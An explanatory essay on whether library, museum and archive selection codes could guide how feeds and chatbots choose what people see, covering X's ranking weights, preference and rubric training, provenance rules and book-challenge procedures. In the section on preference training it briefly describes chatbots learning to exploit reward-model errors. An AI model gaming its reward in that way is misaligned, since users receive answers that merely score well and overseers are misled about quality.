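# Library and Museum Selection Norms as a Guide to What AI Systems Show People

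## How feeds, search tools and chatbots are trained to choose what people see

Curation means choosing, from more material than anyone can take in, what to keep, what to show and how to describe it. Librarians, museum curators and archivists do this under written professional codes, which cover matters such as selection, disputed subjects and recording where things came from. Social media feeds, search engines and chatbots do a version of this when they surface an item, source or viewpoint, which means showing it to a user in a list or a written answer.

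What these systems show people depends heavily on their training target, the quantity that engineers train or tune them to increase. For a feed, the target is usually some form of engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, replies and shares. Chatbot developers rely on preference training, which uses people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The question is whether the curators' codes could serve as a target for such systems, a limit on them, or at least a test of their output.

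Dempsey compared library catalogues with commercial recommendation systems in *Recommendation and Ranganathan*, written when Netflix was offering a million dollars for a film recommender 10% better than its own. Dempsey observed that catalogues search descriptions written by professionals, while Google and Amazon also draw on traces of use, such as which pages people link to and what shoppers buy. He thought the two approaches could work together. The librarian S. R. Ranganathan had told the profession to save the time of the user, and a good recommendation does that. But a click is a different kind of evidence from a cataloguer's description, because it records something about the person who clicked rather than a judgement about the item.

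### Four points of selection

Developers make the earliest selection when they decide what goes into a model's training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which researchers removed documents likely to make a language model produce certain trigger phrases. A model trained on the remaining documents wrote less harmful text but was slightly worse at modelling language. Other attempts to reduce toxic output have left models worse at handling text from under-represented groups, a problem similar to a gap in a library's collection.

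Retrieval comes next, when the system fetches a manageable set of items from a huge stock. Ranking puts that set in order but cannot restore a source that retrieval missed. In a chatbot, the last selection happens in the wording of the answer, since a paragraph can give one view three sentences and another half a clause. A feed selects mainly by retrieval and ranking. A chatbot without a search tool selects through its training data and its wording, and a chatbot with one selects at all four points.

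### How a feed arrives at its order

In 2022, a team that included people from universities, Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC described the usual design of a recommender, the software behind a personalised feed (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*). Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation, a fast and rough filter, then narrows what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. A scoring step gives each item a number, typically a prediction of how the user will engage with it. Finally, a re-ranking step compares the top items with one another so that one topic or source does not fill the screen.

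Services differ in what they have available to recommend. A news organisation recommends its own articles, a music service recommends what publishers supply, and a social network recommends whatever its users post, without reviewing it first. A library is most like the music service, because somebody chose its holdings before anyone searched them. Since nobody selects a social network's posts in advance, standards written for acquiring books would have to be applied later, when the system filters and scores the posts.

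X, formerly Twitter, made the scoring step unusually visible in August 2026 by publishing the code and working weights of its For You feed. Commenters under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that nobody outside the company can confirm that X runs the published version. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces a request through the published code, which gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The extra 15 can replace posts that a visibility check drops after ranking.

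For each candidate, a model predicts how likely this particular viewer is to take each of several dozen actions. The main part of the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is the weight X gives it. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the August weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link to share it. The weights were negative for blocking the author (−31.2), choosing "not interested" (−43.2), muting (−58.8) and reporting (−234). These weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people did, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The predicted chance of a report is on average over a thousand times lower than that of a like, so it needs a large weight to have a noticeable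 effect.

A small example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a town plans to close its swimming pool and a viewer's feed has three candidate posts about it. The probabilities are invented, and the sum uses only four actions.

| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | "Not interested" | Score, weight −43.2 | Score, weight −55.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the council | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.136 |
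| Summary of the pool's accounts | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.204 | 0.179 |
| Old photograph of the pool | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.104 | 0.079 |

The insult's first score is 0.5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.08 + 20 × 0.002 − 43.2 × 0.006, or 0.211. Most of that comes from expected replies, and the insult ranks first. The last column keeps the same posts, viewer and predictions and changes only the weight on "not interested", which moves the summary of the accounts into first place. X had made this change, from −43.2 to −55.72, by early December 2026, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, who reads each release of the code.

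Setting such weights is an editorial decision, even if it looks like engineering, and platforms revise them often. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets in the formula Twitter released in 2023. In August 2026, a reply counted as much as five retweets.

Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that arises in ordinary use of a product and that people *think* correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Because the correlation is imperfect, platforms also use other signals to rank items. Some score the credibility of a source. Facebook has asked users in surveys whether a post was worth their time. Sweden's public broadcaster has its editors rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan, so professional judgement already contributes to some rankings.

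Balance, the representation of differing views on a disputed matter, is harder to build into a recommender because it is a property of a set of items, and most recommenders score items one at a time. X's model cannot compare candidates during scoring, so a post's score is the same whether or not the rest of the page agrees with it. X makes its adjustments afterwards. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score. Another step gives up some predicted engagement to keep similar posts apart. These rules spread out authors and subjects, but as JOPR describes them, none tests whether opposing views of the swimming pool reach the same reader.

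### How a chatbot learns from preferences

A chatbot produces a single text instead of a list like a feed's, so its developers need a numerical score for the whole answer. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the standard method in their paper on InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that they trained to follow instructions.

They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and did so for some 33,000 prompts. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, a better answer and a worse one. From the pairs the team trained a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, r, for any answer. A formula ties the numbers to the choices:

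P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. If answers A and B have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeler prefers A. Equal rewards give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log of the probability it gave to the labeler's actual choice. In the example, that penalty is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B, so it is larger for the less likely choice. Adding 100 to every reward would change nothing because only differences affect the result, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a "proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

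In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. With enough of this training, the chatbot produces answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the chatbot becomes less like the version that imitated the contractors. A later shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model, though *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) derives it from the same formula of score minus penalty.

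The method is very effective at producing answers that labelers prefer. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most of the prompts came from other people. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

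Disagreement among labelers also gets lost in training. Suppose six labelers in ten prefer an answer that leads with one side of a dispute. The reward model fits this with a reward difference of about 0.4 between the two answers. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards the majority's answer for every user, and only the drift penalty limits that push. A librarian whose readers were split six to four would be unlikely to buy books only for the majority.

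### Training on a written text

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced part of the human labelling with a list of principles. They had a model answer provocative prompts, criticise each answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrite the answer. They trained a model on the rewrites, used it to generate pairs of answers, and asked another model which answer in each pair better fitted a principle. Under one principle, the better answer was the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. They trained a preference model on about 183,000 of these machine judgements and 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness, then followed the same procedure as InstructGPT.

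This method is attractive for curation because a professional code is already a text, and a developer can change the target by editing that text, without collecting new labels about harm. There is also a precedent for borrowing from public institutions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) mentions Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers took their principles from Swiss constitutional values. But the method showed drawbacks early on. Bai and colleagues had picked their principles ad hoc, and too much training produced models that added stock phrases of reassurance to their answers.

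More recent work splits the text into a checklist, or rubric, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A grading model marks each criterion as met or unmet. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the reward is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the highest possible total. For example, a rubric for answers on disputed subjects might give a weight of 3 to naming sources, 2 to stating the main opposing view, and 1 to separating fact from opinion. An answer that leaves out the opposing view but meets the other two criteria would score 4/6, or 0.67. The feed formula is also a weighted sum, but it uses predictions of what viewers will do, such as reply, instead of marks for meeting a standard.

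Such training improves performance on some criteria more than others. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with 402 prompts in which the average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then fell. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and fact stayed unmet. A curator's standards are mostly about content, so they may be harder to train on.

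### Objective, constraint or check

A standard from a curator's code could be applied to these systems as an objective, a constraint or a check. An *objective* is a quantity that training or ranking is designed to increase, either alone or added to others. A *constraint* is a condition the output must meet, however well it scores otherwise. A *check* is a measurement made afterwards, which doesn't change the training or ranking unless someone acts on the result.

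Suppose the three posts about the swimming pool are ranked with the August weights. There is also a rule that factual claims should name a source, and only the insult breaks it. As part of the objective, the rule might subtract 0.05 from the insult's score, which would drop it to second place. A penalty of only 0.005 would leave the insult first, because its expected replies would outweigh the penalty. As a constraint, the rule would remove the insult whatever its score. As a check, the rule would not change the order, but somebody would note that the top post had failed.

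All of these uses already exist. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that the same rubric score can measure a model or serve as its reward, so engineers can use a criterion either way without changing its wording. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers answers about images, most criteria earn partial credit, but a confirmed breach of a "pitfall" criterion cancels all other credit. Stray and colleagues describe numeric guardrails that limit how much any later product change may reduce a feed's diversity, and teams that keep monitoring diversity after launch.

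The choice between an objective and a constraint matters because measures tend to become less reliable once people optimise for them. Stray and colleagues give the example of teachers who teach to the test. X has had this problem with replies. Mick reports that in November 2026 X added labels for posts that fish for replies and a rule that gives such posts no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force. An objective is fully exposed to this pressure, while a constraint is less exposed, mostly near the threshold, where a post can do just enough to pass.

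A check escapes most of the optimization pressure as long as it stays separate from training. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a model on medical prompts with machine-written rubrics, then graded its answers to 500 other prompts on criteria written by physicians. The separation was still incomplete because one model graded the answers in both stages, so any quirk in its grading could have raised the trained model's scores in both training and evaluation. A team that keeps whichever version does best on a check also gradually turns that check into an objective.

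How precise the code's wording must be depends on whether it is used as an objective, a constraint or a check. An objective has to measure degrees of quality, so that it can distinguish a good selection from a slightly better one. A constraint needs a clear cutoff that a machine can apply millions of times a day. A check can use a vaguer standard if a competent person has time to read the results.

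## What the written codes of libraries, museums and archives require

The American Library Association (ALA), the main professional body for librarians in the United States, publishes model texts that each library can use to write its own policy for choosing books. According to ALA's *Selection & Reconsideration Policy Toolkit for Public, School, & Academic Libraries*, every library should have a written policy on what it acquires and discards and how it reviews complaints. The governing board should approve the policy, and the whole staff should know it.

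### A list of criteria without weights

Such a policy centers on its selection criteria, the standards the library uses to decide what to acquire. ALA's *Selection Criteria* lists 32 sample criteria for public libraries. Nine are general, including cost, relevance to community needs, attention from critics, potential user appeal and requests by patrons. Another 17 concern content, including authority, objectivity, clarity, depth, originality and the representation of diverse points of view. The remaining six cover practical matters for electronic sources, such as whether several people can use a source at once.

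User appeal and patron requests are on the same list as authority and objectivity. One of the five review sources that ALA recommends to public libraries is Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. School libraries should look for a high degree of user appeal, but the sample list for academic libraries includes neither appeal nor requests. Librarians thus accept some of the same evidence that a feed uses, but they weigh it along with many other considerations.

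ALA adds that an item need not meet all the criteria and leaves each library to decide their relative importance, so a program could not rank books from this list alone. Suppose a library can afford a thriller or a history of public swimming pools, but not both. The thriller meets the criteria of user appeal and patron requests, and the history meets those of authority, depth and relevance to the community. If each criterion counts for one point, the history wins by three points to two. If patron requests count for three points instead, the thriller wins by four to three.

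More generally, when each of two items meets a criterion that the other fails, either can rank first, depending on how the criteria are weighted. The list alone ranks one item above another only when the first meets every criterion that the second meets and at least one more. A developer who used the list as a training rubric would have to choose the weights, and those would decide most of the hard cases. The list would also be a very weak constraint, because almost any published book meets at least one criterion.

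Another criterion on the list is a book's relation to the existing collection, so the book's value depends on what the library already owns. A biography of a politician may be a poor purchase for a library that already has three and a good one for a library that has none. A feed like X's could apply this criterion only at the re-ranking step.

Similar standards govern what a library discards. ALA's *Evaluating Library Collections* (1973, last amended 2019) lists accuracy, currency, budget, usage and community interest among the acceptable reasons for adding or removing a work. A library may discard a book because nobody borrows it, but ALA considers it censorship to discard or refuse to buy a book merely because it is controversial. When a work's views now seem outdated or offensive, ALA prefers that libraries keep it and add context.

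### Balance without equal amounts

The ALA's *Library Bill of Rights* (1939) is a short statement of professional policy, not a law. Under its first article, libraries should not exclude materials because of the origin, background or views of their creators. The second article, which ALA's *Equity, Diversity, Inclusion, and Belonging* repeats, directs libraries to provide materials presenting all points of view on current and historical issues and forbids removing materials because of partisan or doctrinal disapproval.

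No library can hold literally "all points of view". ALA publishes interpretations that explain how to apply the articles, and the one on collections addresses quantity. The council papers in ALA (2025) show both its old and new wording. The 2019 version did not require "a one-to-one equivalence for each viewpoint". The current version, ALA's *Diverse and Inclusive Collections*, states more plainly that a balanced collection need not contain every viewpoint in equal amounts. Local policies take the same position. Euclid Public Library's *Materials and Resources Selection Policy* describes balance as a diversity of materials, "not necessarily an equality of numbers".

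ALA instead calls for "equity in content and ideas", taking account of structural inequalities and of whether accurate, timely materials exist. It does not give a ratio. A library with ten books on a local dispute could presumably divide them eight to two or six to four, but ten to none would be hard to defend if the other side had produced accurate, recent books. The two considerations can also conflict, because attention to structural inequality favours views that publishers have neglected, and those views are likely to have fewer accurate books available.

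The 2025 revision no longer names "unexpressed information needs" as something libraries should buy for. The older text listed them alongside popular demand and gaps in the collection. The new text says that libraries should include materials that are popular, diverse or both, and librarians may still look for unexpressed needs under that wording. The omission matters for AI because a record of clicks or requests cannot show a need that nobody has acted on.

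Owning a book does little for balance if readers cannot find it. The 2025 council papers therefore distinguish directional aids from prejudicial labels. A directional aid, such as a "mystery" sticker on a novel, helps people find things, and they can ignore it. A prejudicial label rests on a judgement about a work's content or its creator, and it warns readers, discourages them or blocks access. Even if the library means well, a directional aid becomes prejudicial if the library uses it to make a book harder to reach, for example by moving every book with a certain sticker to a shelf that readers must ask staff to open.

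This would be a demanding rule for a feed. It would allow a topic tag, but probably not a credibility score that pushed posts down the page. ALA allows a library catalogue to show a rating if the source of the rating is clear, so a platform following the same reasoning could display the score without ranking by it. But a feed could not follow the rule completely, because a ranked list always makes some items harder to find than others, as shelves do to a lesser degree.

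### Selecting and censoring

In the classic 1953 article *Not Censorship But Selection*, Asheim pointed out that two books cannot stand in the same place on a shelf, so some will always be less accessible. Asheim's main question was whether a librarian who turns a book down differs from a censor. A reader who wants to borrow James Joyce's *Ulysses* goes without it whether customs officers kept it out of the country, a pressure group forced it off the shelves, or the librarian decided not to buy it. Asheim set aside books that the law forbids, since the librarian has no choice about those.

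Asheim then tried several ways of distinguishing the librarian from the censor and found none adequate. The librarian's limited reach is not enough, because the one library a librarian controls may be a small town's only source of books. Lack of money and space explains only some refusals, because librarians would refuse certain books even with unlimited funds. Librarians and censors also both appeal to the author's sincerity, the quality of the writing, the likely effect on readers and the customs of the community, and Asheim conceded that their standards are "essentially the same". A reader who hates a book's ideas will easily conclude that its author is insincere and writes badly.

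Asheim argued that selectors and censors differ in how they apply the standards. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book and judges it as a whole, so that its merits can outweigh its faults, whereas a censor looks for reasons to reject it and may need only a single passage. The selector judges the book by its contents, but the censor may also hold the author's politics, nationality or marriage against it. The selector also presumes in favour of liberty of thought and trusts readers to judge for themselves. By this test, a librarian who avoids a book for fear of trouble is censoring too.

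Much of this depends on motive, and Asheim admitted that people describe their own motives generously, so he said we have to check their claims against what they do. The people who build a ranking system have motives too, but anyone with access to its rules can also see how those rules treat merits and faults. A weighted sum lets merits outweigh faults, as Asheim's selector would. A veto, such as the "pitfall" criterion in *V-Rubrics* that cancels all other credit, works more like Asheim's censor. A veto is not always wrong, though, since a rule against invented citations is very different from a ban on *Ulysses*.

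An early dispute over automated selection concerned the same distinction. Some libraries had put filters on their public computers and argued that the software did what a librarian does when declining to buy a book. Pinnell-Stevens rejected the comparison in a 2002 article, *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*. The filter companies kept their lists of blocked sites secret, so a library could not review what it was excluding, and it might be unable to restore a site without the company's help. The filters also looked only for objectionable material, never for valuable material. By contrast, a library that receives books from a vendor under an approval plan keeps control of every decision. Two of these objections suggest questions to ask about any AI product: can the library see what the system rejected, and can it reverse the rejection?

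### Provenance in museums

A museum must consider more than an object's merits when deciding whether to acquire it. The International Council of Museums (ICOM) adopted a revised code of ethics on 25 June 2026, with 85.90% in favour, according to CIMAM's *ICOM Code of Ethics* (2026). The Museums Association's *Icom adopts revised code of ethics for museums* (2026) traces the revision to a 2019 decision to review the 2004 code. Accepting the code is a condition of ICOM membership, and ICOM's executive board enforces it.

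ICOM (2026) tells museums to publish a collections policy and follow it, but gives no list of merits like the one for libraries. Each museum decides what kinds of objects it wants. The code is much more specific about where objects come from. It defines provenance as an item's complete history and ownership, from its creation or discovery to the present, and due diligence as making every effort to establish the facts before acting, especially the source and history of an object on offer.

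Museums should exercise due diligence on every acquisition and take nothing from occupied territories. They should acquire an object only if they have "no reasonable cause to believe" that someone collected it without authorisation or by destructive or exploitative methods. This rule is a constraint, so a museum should turn down a magnificent statue if there is good reason to think that thieves dug it up, however many visitors would come to see it.

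Applying the cutoff still takes judgement. Suppose a statue's sale records go back only to 1975. The museum might search thoroughly, find no sign of theft and conclude that it has met the standard, even though it lacks the complete history in ICOM's definition. "Every effort" and "reasonable cause" are standards for how well someone investigated. A chatbot that cites web pages would meet a similar standard by tracing a claim through the pages that copied it to whoever first made it, and telling the user how far back it got.

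The duties in ICOM's code continue after acquisition. Museums should research the provenance of everything they hold and, if they find a problem, discuss the object's future. They should make complete records public, except for confidential or sensitive information. They should also clearly and permanently mark copies of an object as facsimiles. This last rule suggests that written summaries should also be labeled, and the originals kept easy to access.

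Research into an object's past can also change how a museum describes it. *Social Inclusion in Curated Contexts* (Huang and Liem, 2022) describes the renaming of a portrait by Simon Maris in the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. In 2015 its title, a derogatory racial description from the 1970s, set off a public debate, and the museum renamed it "Young Woman with a Fan". Researchers later found from the Maris family's papers that the sitter was a 12-year-old called Isabella. The portrait now bears her name, which is more accurate than the tactful title it replaced.

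ICOM also wants museums to promote plural interpretations of heritage, but says the information they present should be accurate and based on the relevant academic disciplines, traditional knowledge or belief systems. A label for a mask could give both an archaeologist's account of its origin and the account of the community whose ancestors wore it. ICOM does not say what to do when the two accounts contradict each other, or how much space each should get.

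Museums can use audience feedback to plan exhibitions and educational activities, just as libraries can consider patron requests. But museums should resist financial and political influence and keep control of their content, whoever funds them. This would be harder for a company that runs an advertising-funded feed than for a museum, because viewing time is part of what the company sells.

### Provenance in archives

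Archivists arrange records by provenance, which means keeping one creator's records together, apart from those of others, and where possible in the order in which the creator kept them. A council's letter about closing a swimming pool stays in the council's file, next to the memo it answers, instead of going into a general box about swimming. A historian can then see who wrote the letter, in what capacity, and what it was replying to. An AI system that cuts documents into passages and retrieves them separately loses this context unless it stores it with each passage.

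Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, argued that people who collect data for machine learning should learn from archives. They described the usual practice of taking whatever was plentiful online as laissez-faire. Their case study was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on some 8 million documents linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. Reddit users had in effect selected the training text by voting, although they were judging posts for other purposes. Jo and Gebru pointed out that online data tends to over-represent younger people and richer countries.

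An archive starts from a mission statement, a public commitment to collect material on certain subjects or people. The Schlesinger Library at Radcliffe College, for instance, documents the lives of women. Its staff can look for material anywhere, while a developer who starts from Reddit gets material only from Reddit's users. Jo and Gebru suggest the same approach for datasets. If a collection of images had the stated aim of showing women in various occupations, contributors could see what was still missing.

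The Hoover Archives, which Jo and Gebru use as their example, work in stages:

1. A committee sets the mission.
2. A committee turns the mission into a more detailed policy on what to collect and where to look.
3. Curators appraise each group of sources for its fit with the mission, its rarity, the authenticity of its provenance and its value to future generations.
4. Staff go through the folders or single documents, index them and discard some as private or irrelevant.

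Archivists also record these decisions so that later users can learn how the collection came about. Nobody could appraise 8 million web pages one by one, but the third stage deals with whole groups of sources, and a developer could appraise websites at that level and record the reasons.

Jo and Gebru also draw lessons from other archival practices. Some archives let communities describe their own materials and decide who may see them. Small institutions share costs in consortia, and archivists who break the professional code can lose their membership of the profession's association. But careful collecting is slow and expensive, critics of community archives say that quality falls as the number of contributors grows, and consortia have produced much bureaucracy. Until the 1960s, archives mostly preserved the papers of governments and social elites, so a mission statement does not guarantee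 a fair collection, though it does give critics something definite to object to. The proposal also rests on parallels between archives and machine learning. Jo and Gebru did not test it by training models on data collected in both ways and comparing them.

### Pluriformity in Dutch law

In the Netherlands, some of these values have legal force. Article 4 of the public library law of 2015 bases the public task of libraries on independence, reliability, accessibility, pluriformity (the presence of many different views and forms of expression) and authenticity. Huang and Liem were struck that neutrality was not on the list. An agreement between public authorities and library organisations, published in the Dutch state gazette (Staatscourant, 2024), quotes the article and takes its five values as a starting point.

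The national library nevertheless made neutrality one of its eight principles for using AI, meaning that AI should not steer users in directions they might not choose without it. Dutch library strategy papers raise the concern that AI filtering could narrow what readers see. If a reader borrows books from only one side of a political dispute, neutrality in the national library's sense would leave that reader's recommendations alone, while a duty of pluriformity might add something from the other side. Huang and Liem suggest that a responsible library recommender perhaps *should* lead people beyond their usual choices.

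Article 4 does not specify whether pluriformity applies to the library's whole collection or to what each reader sees. The distinction hardly mattered for printed books, because everyone walked past the same shelves. It matters for a personalised system, which can hold every view in its index and still show each reader only one.

### ALA's guidance on AI

Museums still show every visitor to an exhibition the same objects and adapt the explanations to different audiences, as Huang and Liem observe. Recommenders instead choose different items for each person and present them in much the same way. ALA's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (2026), which a working group prepared for the association's annual conference in June, recommends that libraries preserve something like a common selection that all their users see. Its recommendations cover chatbots, recommenders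 and AI features inside library catalogues. They are addressed to libraries that buy such products, so they would influence developers mainly through purchasing.

ALA warns that AI can threaten intellectual freedom when systems hide how they rank information or "optimize engagement at the expense of attention, reflection, and independent judgment". This is not an objection to all use of engagement data, and it is consistent with selection criteria that include user appeal. ALA does not propose a way to measure reflection or independent judgement, which a developer would need to tell when the harm to them had become too great.

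ALA recommends that librarians audit ranking, recommendation and personalisation when they install a system, after any major change and on a regular schedule. They should look for patterns that reduce the visibility of particular topics, authors, viewpoints, languages or communities. If a vendor will not allow a full audit, the library should record the refusal and work from what it can see, such as the system's outputs, its settings and complaints from users.

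ALA sets neither a baseline nor a threshold for judging whether visibility has been reduced, so two careful auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same figures. Suppose Spanish books are 12% of a library's collection and 9% of its loans. Before a software update they made up 10% of first-page search results, and afterwards they make up 9.5%. The new figure is below their share of the collection and slightly below the earlier figure, but above their share of loans.

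The recommendation on access is easier to test. Under it, libraries should offer, alongside any AI-enhanced search, predictable and explainable ways to search and browse that work the same for everyone, such as looking up a known title, browsing by subject or reading a list in date order. A tester can enter the same search from two accounts and compare the results. But the rule doesn't change the personalised ranking, and it may do little for readers who use only that ranking.

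ALA also tells libraries to oppose AI tools that suppress, deprioritise or label materials, or recommend their removal, in ways that narrow viewpoint diversity or disproportionately affect marginalised voices. This extends the old rule against exclusion to ranking, so ALA treats pushing a book to the fortieth page of results as a possible breach, even though the book is still in the collection.

The table compares these norms. "Item" means a single book, object or post, "collection" means the set it belongs to, and "process" means the way people make and record decisions. The rules about process and origin come closest to yes-or-no tests. The rules about balance exclude some extremes but don't specify amounts.

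| Norm | Governs | Test it supplies | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALA selection criteria | Mostly the item | Does it meet one or more criteria? | The weights, and the choice among items that qualify |
| Library Bill of Rights | Item and collection | Did someone exclude a work for its views or its creator's background? Is a point of view missing? | Which points of view count |
| ALA on balance | Collection | None in numbers; equal amounts are unnecessary | What equity requires on a given subject |
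| ALA on labels | Process | Does the label help people find a work, or discourage and restrict them? | When a helpful label starts to restrict |
| Asheim on selecting and censoring | Process | Did the selector judge the whole work and look for reasons to keep it? | The selector's real motive |
| ICOM on due diligence | Item | Did the museum research its history first? Is there reasonable cause to suspect wrongdoing? | How much research is enough, and what to do about gaps |
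| ICOM on plural interpretations | Display and description | None in numbers; information must be accurate and well founded | What to do when accounts conflict |
| Archival principle of provenance | Collection | Are one creator's records together and apart from others? | Who counts as the creator |
| Jo and Gebru on datasets | Process | Is there a mission statement and a record of decisions? | What the mission should be |
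| Dutch library law, Article 4 | Library's public task | None; it names five values | How to apply them, and whether pluriformity applies to each reader |
| ALA on audits of ranking | Process | Did the library review the system on installation, after changes and on schedule? | The baseline, and how large a loss of visibility matters |
| ALA on access paths | Process | Can every reader use a route that is not personalised? | How prominent that route should be |

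## How libraries and museums handle objections to what they hold

A library's selection policy also covers how the library handles objections to books. ALA defines a challenge as an attempt to remove or restrict material, so a reader who only says that a novel is disgusting has not challenged it. An item becomes challenged material when someone formally asks the library to remove or restrict it, and the written procedure for reviewing it is called reconsideration.

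### The steps of reconsideration

ALA recommends roughly the following sequence.

1. The reader talks to a supervisor or the library's director. This can clear up a misunderstanding before it becomes a formal case. Under ALA's *Guiding Principles for All Types of Libraries*, anyone who objects can expect the library to take the objection seriously.
2. A reader who is still unhappy fills in a form. ALA's *Formal Reconsideration*, updated in November 2026, has the library note whether the person represents a group, has read the whole work, and has given reasons. A library can also insist on one form per item, which makes it harder to submit a long list copied from a website.
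3. The item stays in circulation during the review. Otherwise, anyone could take a book off the shelves for weeks just by filing a form.
4. A committee reads the whole work and weighs its merits against its faults. This guards against judging a book by its worst page. ALA's *Statement of Policy* also rules out removal on one staff member's authority, so a nervous principal should not be able to act alone.
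5. The committee compares the work with the library's selection criteria. Members are supposed to set their personal beliefs aside.
6. The committee recommends keeping, moving or removing the item. Its report gives both majority and minority opinions, according to ALA's *Reconsideration Committees*, and the person who objected gets a written answer. Written reasons let outsiders check whether the committee applied the criteria.
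7. Either side can appeal to the governing body. If only people who wanted a book removed could appeal, they would get two chances to win and its defenders would get one.

Real procedures follow this model quite closely. The Birdville school district in Texas, whose rules appear in the Michigan Library Association's *School Library Selection Criteria*, warns that some reviews take four to eight weeks. The committee must then send its written decision, with a minority report if needed, within five school days.

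The procedure favours keeping books. The file that staff prepare for the director includes positive reviews, awards and loan figures, but ALA does not ask for negative reviews. That fits Asheim's view that a selector should look for reasons to keep a book. A parent who objects, though, may feel that the library has already decided. A company reviewing its own chatbot would face more suspicion, because it may also have a commercial reason to keep a source.

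### How often libraries follow the procedure

Schools have often skipped these steps. PEN America, a free-expression advocacy group, counted 1,586 school book bans in an early tally. Only 4% resulted from formal challenges by parents or community members (Education Week, 2022). Administrators and board members made most of the other decisions. In Wicomico County, Maryland, the superintendent pulled the memoir *All Boys Aren't Blue* after complaints dominated a public meeting. A committee in Urbandale, Iowa, reviewed the same book and kept it, partly because it "could create empathy for others who are different".

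PEN America started from books that schools had removed or restricted, so its 4% leaves out every challenge that ended with the book still freely available. The Oregon Intellectual Freedom Clearinghouse (2025), run by the state library, counts challenges whatever their outcome. It recorded 50 in the year to June 2025, of which 14 went through a formal process. In 24 others, someone had hidden, stolen or discarded items. The clearinghouse relies partly on voluntary reports and regards its totals as a minimum.

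Some removals happen before anyone complains. PEN America's *The Normalization of Book Banning* (2025) links 2,520 bans in the 2024–25 school year to state laws or the threat of them. A law required the removal in only 3% of these cases, and PEN America attributes the rest to districts' fear of breaking the rules. A reconsideration procedure does little to reverse a quiet removal, because nobody outside the school knows there is a decision to appeal.

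### How challenges end

The available counts give very different pictures of the results.

| Source | Coverage | Kept | Restricted | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 872 formal school challenges filed in 2021–22 | 49% | 17% | 16% |
| Oregon clearinghouse | 68 items in libraries and schools, 2024–25 | 84% | 4% | 9% |
| ALA | 8,596 targeted titles in 2025, counting repeats | At most 23% | 11% | 66% |

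The Washington Post asked school districts what had happened to books that drew formal objections. ALA's *Censorship by the Numbers* (2026) also includes removals after informal pressure, and 94% of the titles in its count came from challenges to whole lists of books. Oregon's high figure calls for caution for a different reason. People had hidden or vandalised 60% of the items, and a library that finds a hidden book can put it back.

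The figures are consistent with formal review protecting books, but they don't establish that it does. The years and places differ, and districts that follow their procedures may also face less pressure. Removals were becoming more common anyway. School Library Journal's *Fewer Book Challenges, but a Sharp Rise in Titles Removed*, a national survey, reports that the incidence of removal after a challenge rose from 19% in 2022 to 30% in 2023. Formal review can also end in restriction. The Post found that 64% of the 28 objections in Nixa, Missouri, led the district to require parents' permission for the book.

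Researchers also disagree about what counts as a ban. PEN America counted 11,982 school bans in 2025–26, including temporary removals, whereas ALA counts only permanent ones (Italie, *PEN America*, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, found that 74% of the books PEN America had listed as banned in 2021–22 were still in school catalogues. One of its fellows told the Post that the system seemed to be working as it should. Shannon Oltmann, a professor of library science at the University of Kentucky, told the paper that an age restriction removes a book in practice, since no middle-school pupil will go to the high school library to find it. An audit of a chatbot would similarly have to decide whether a source counts as excluded if it remains in the index but almost never appears in answers.

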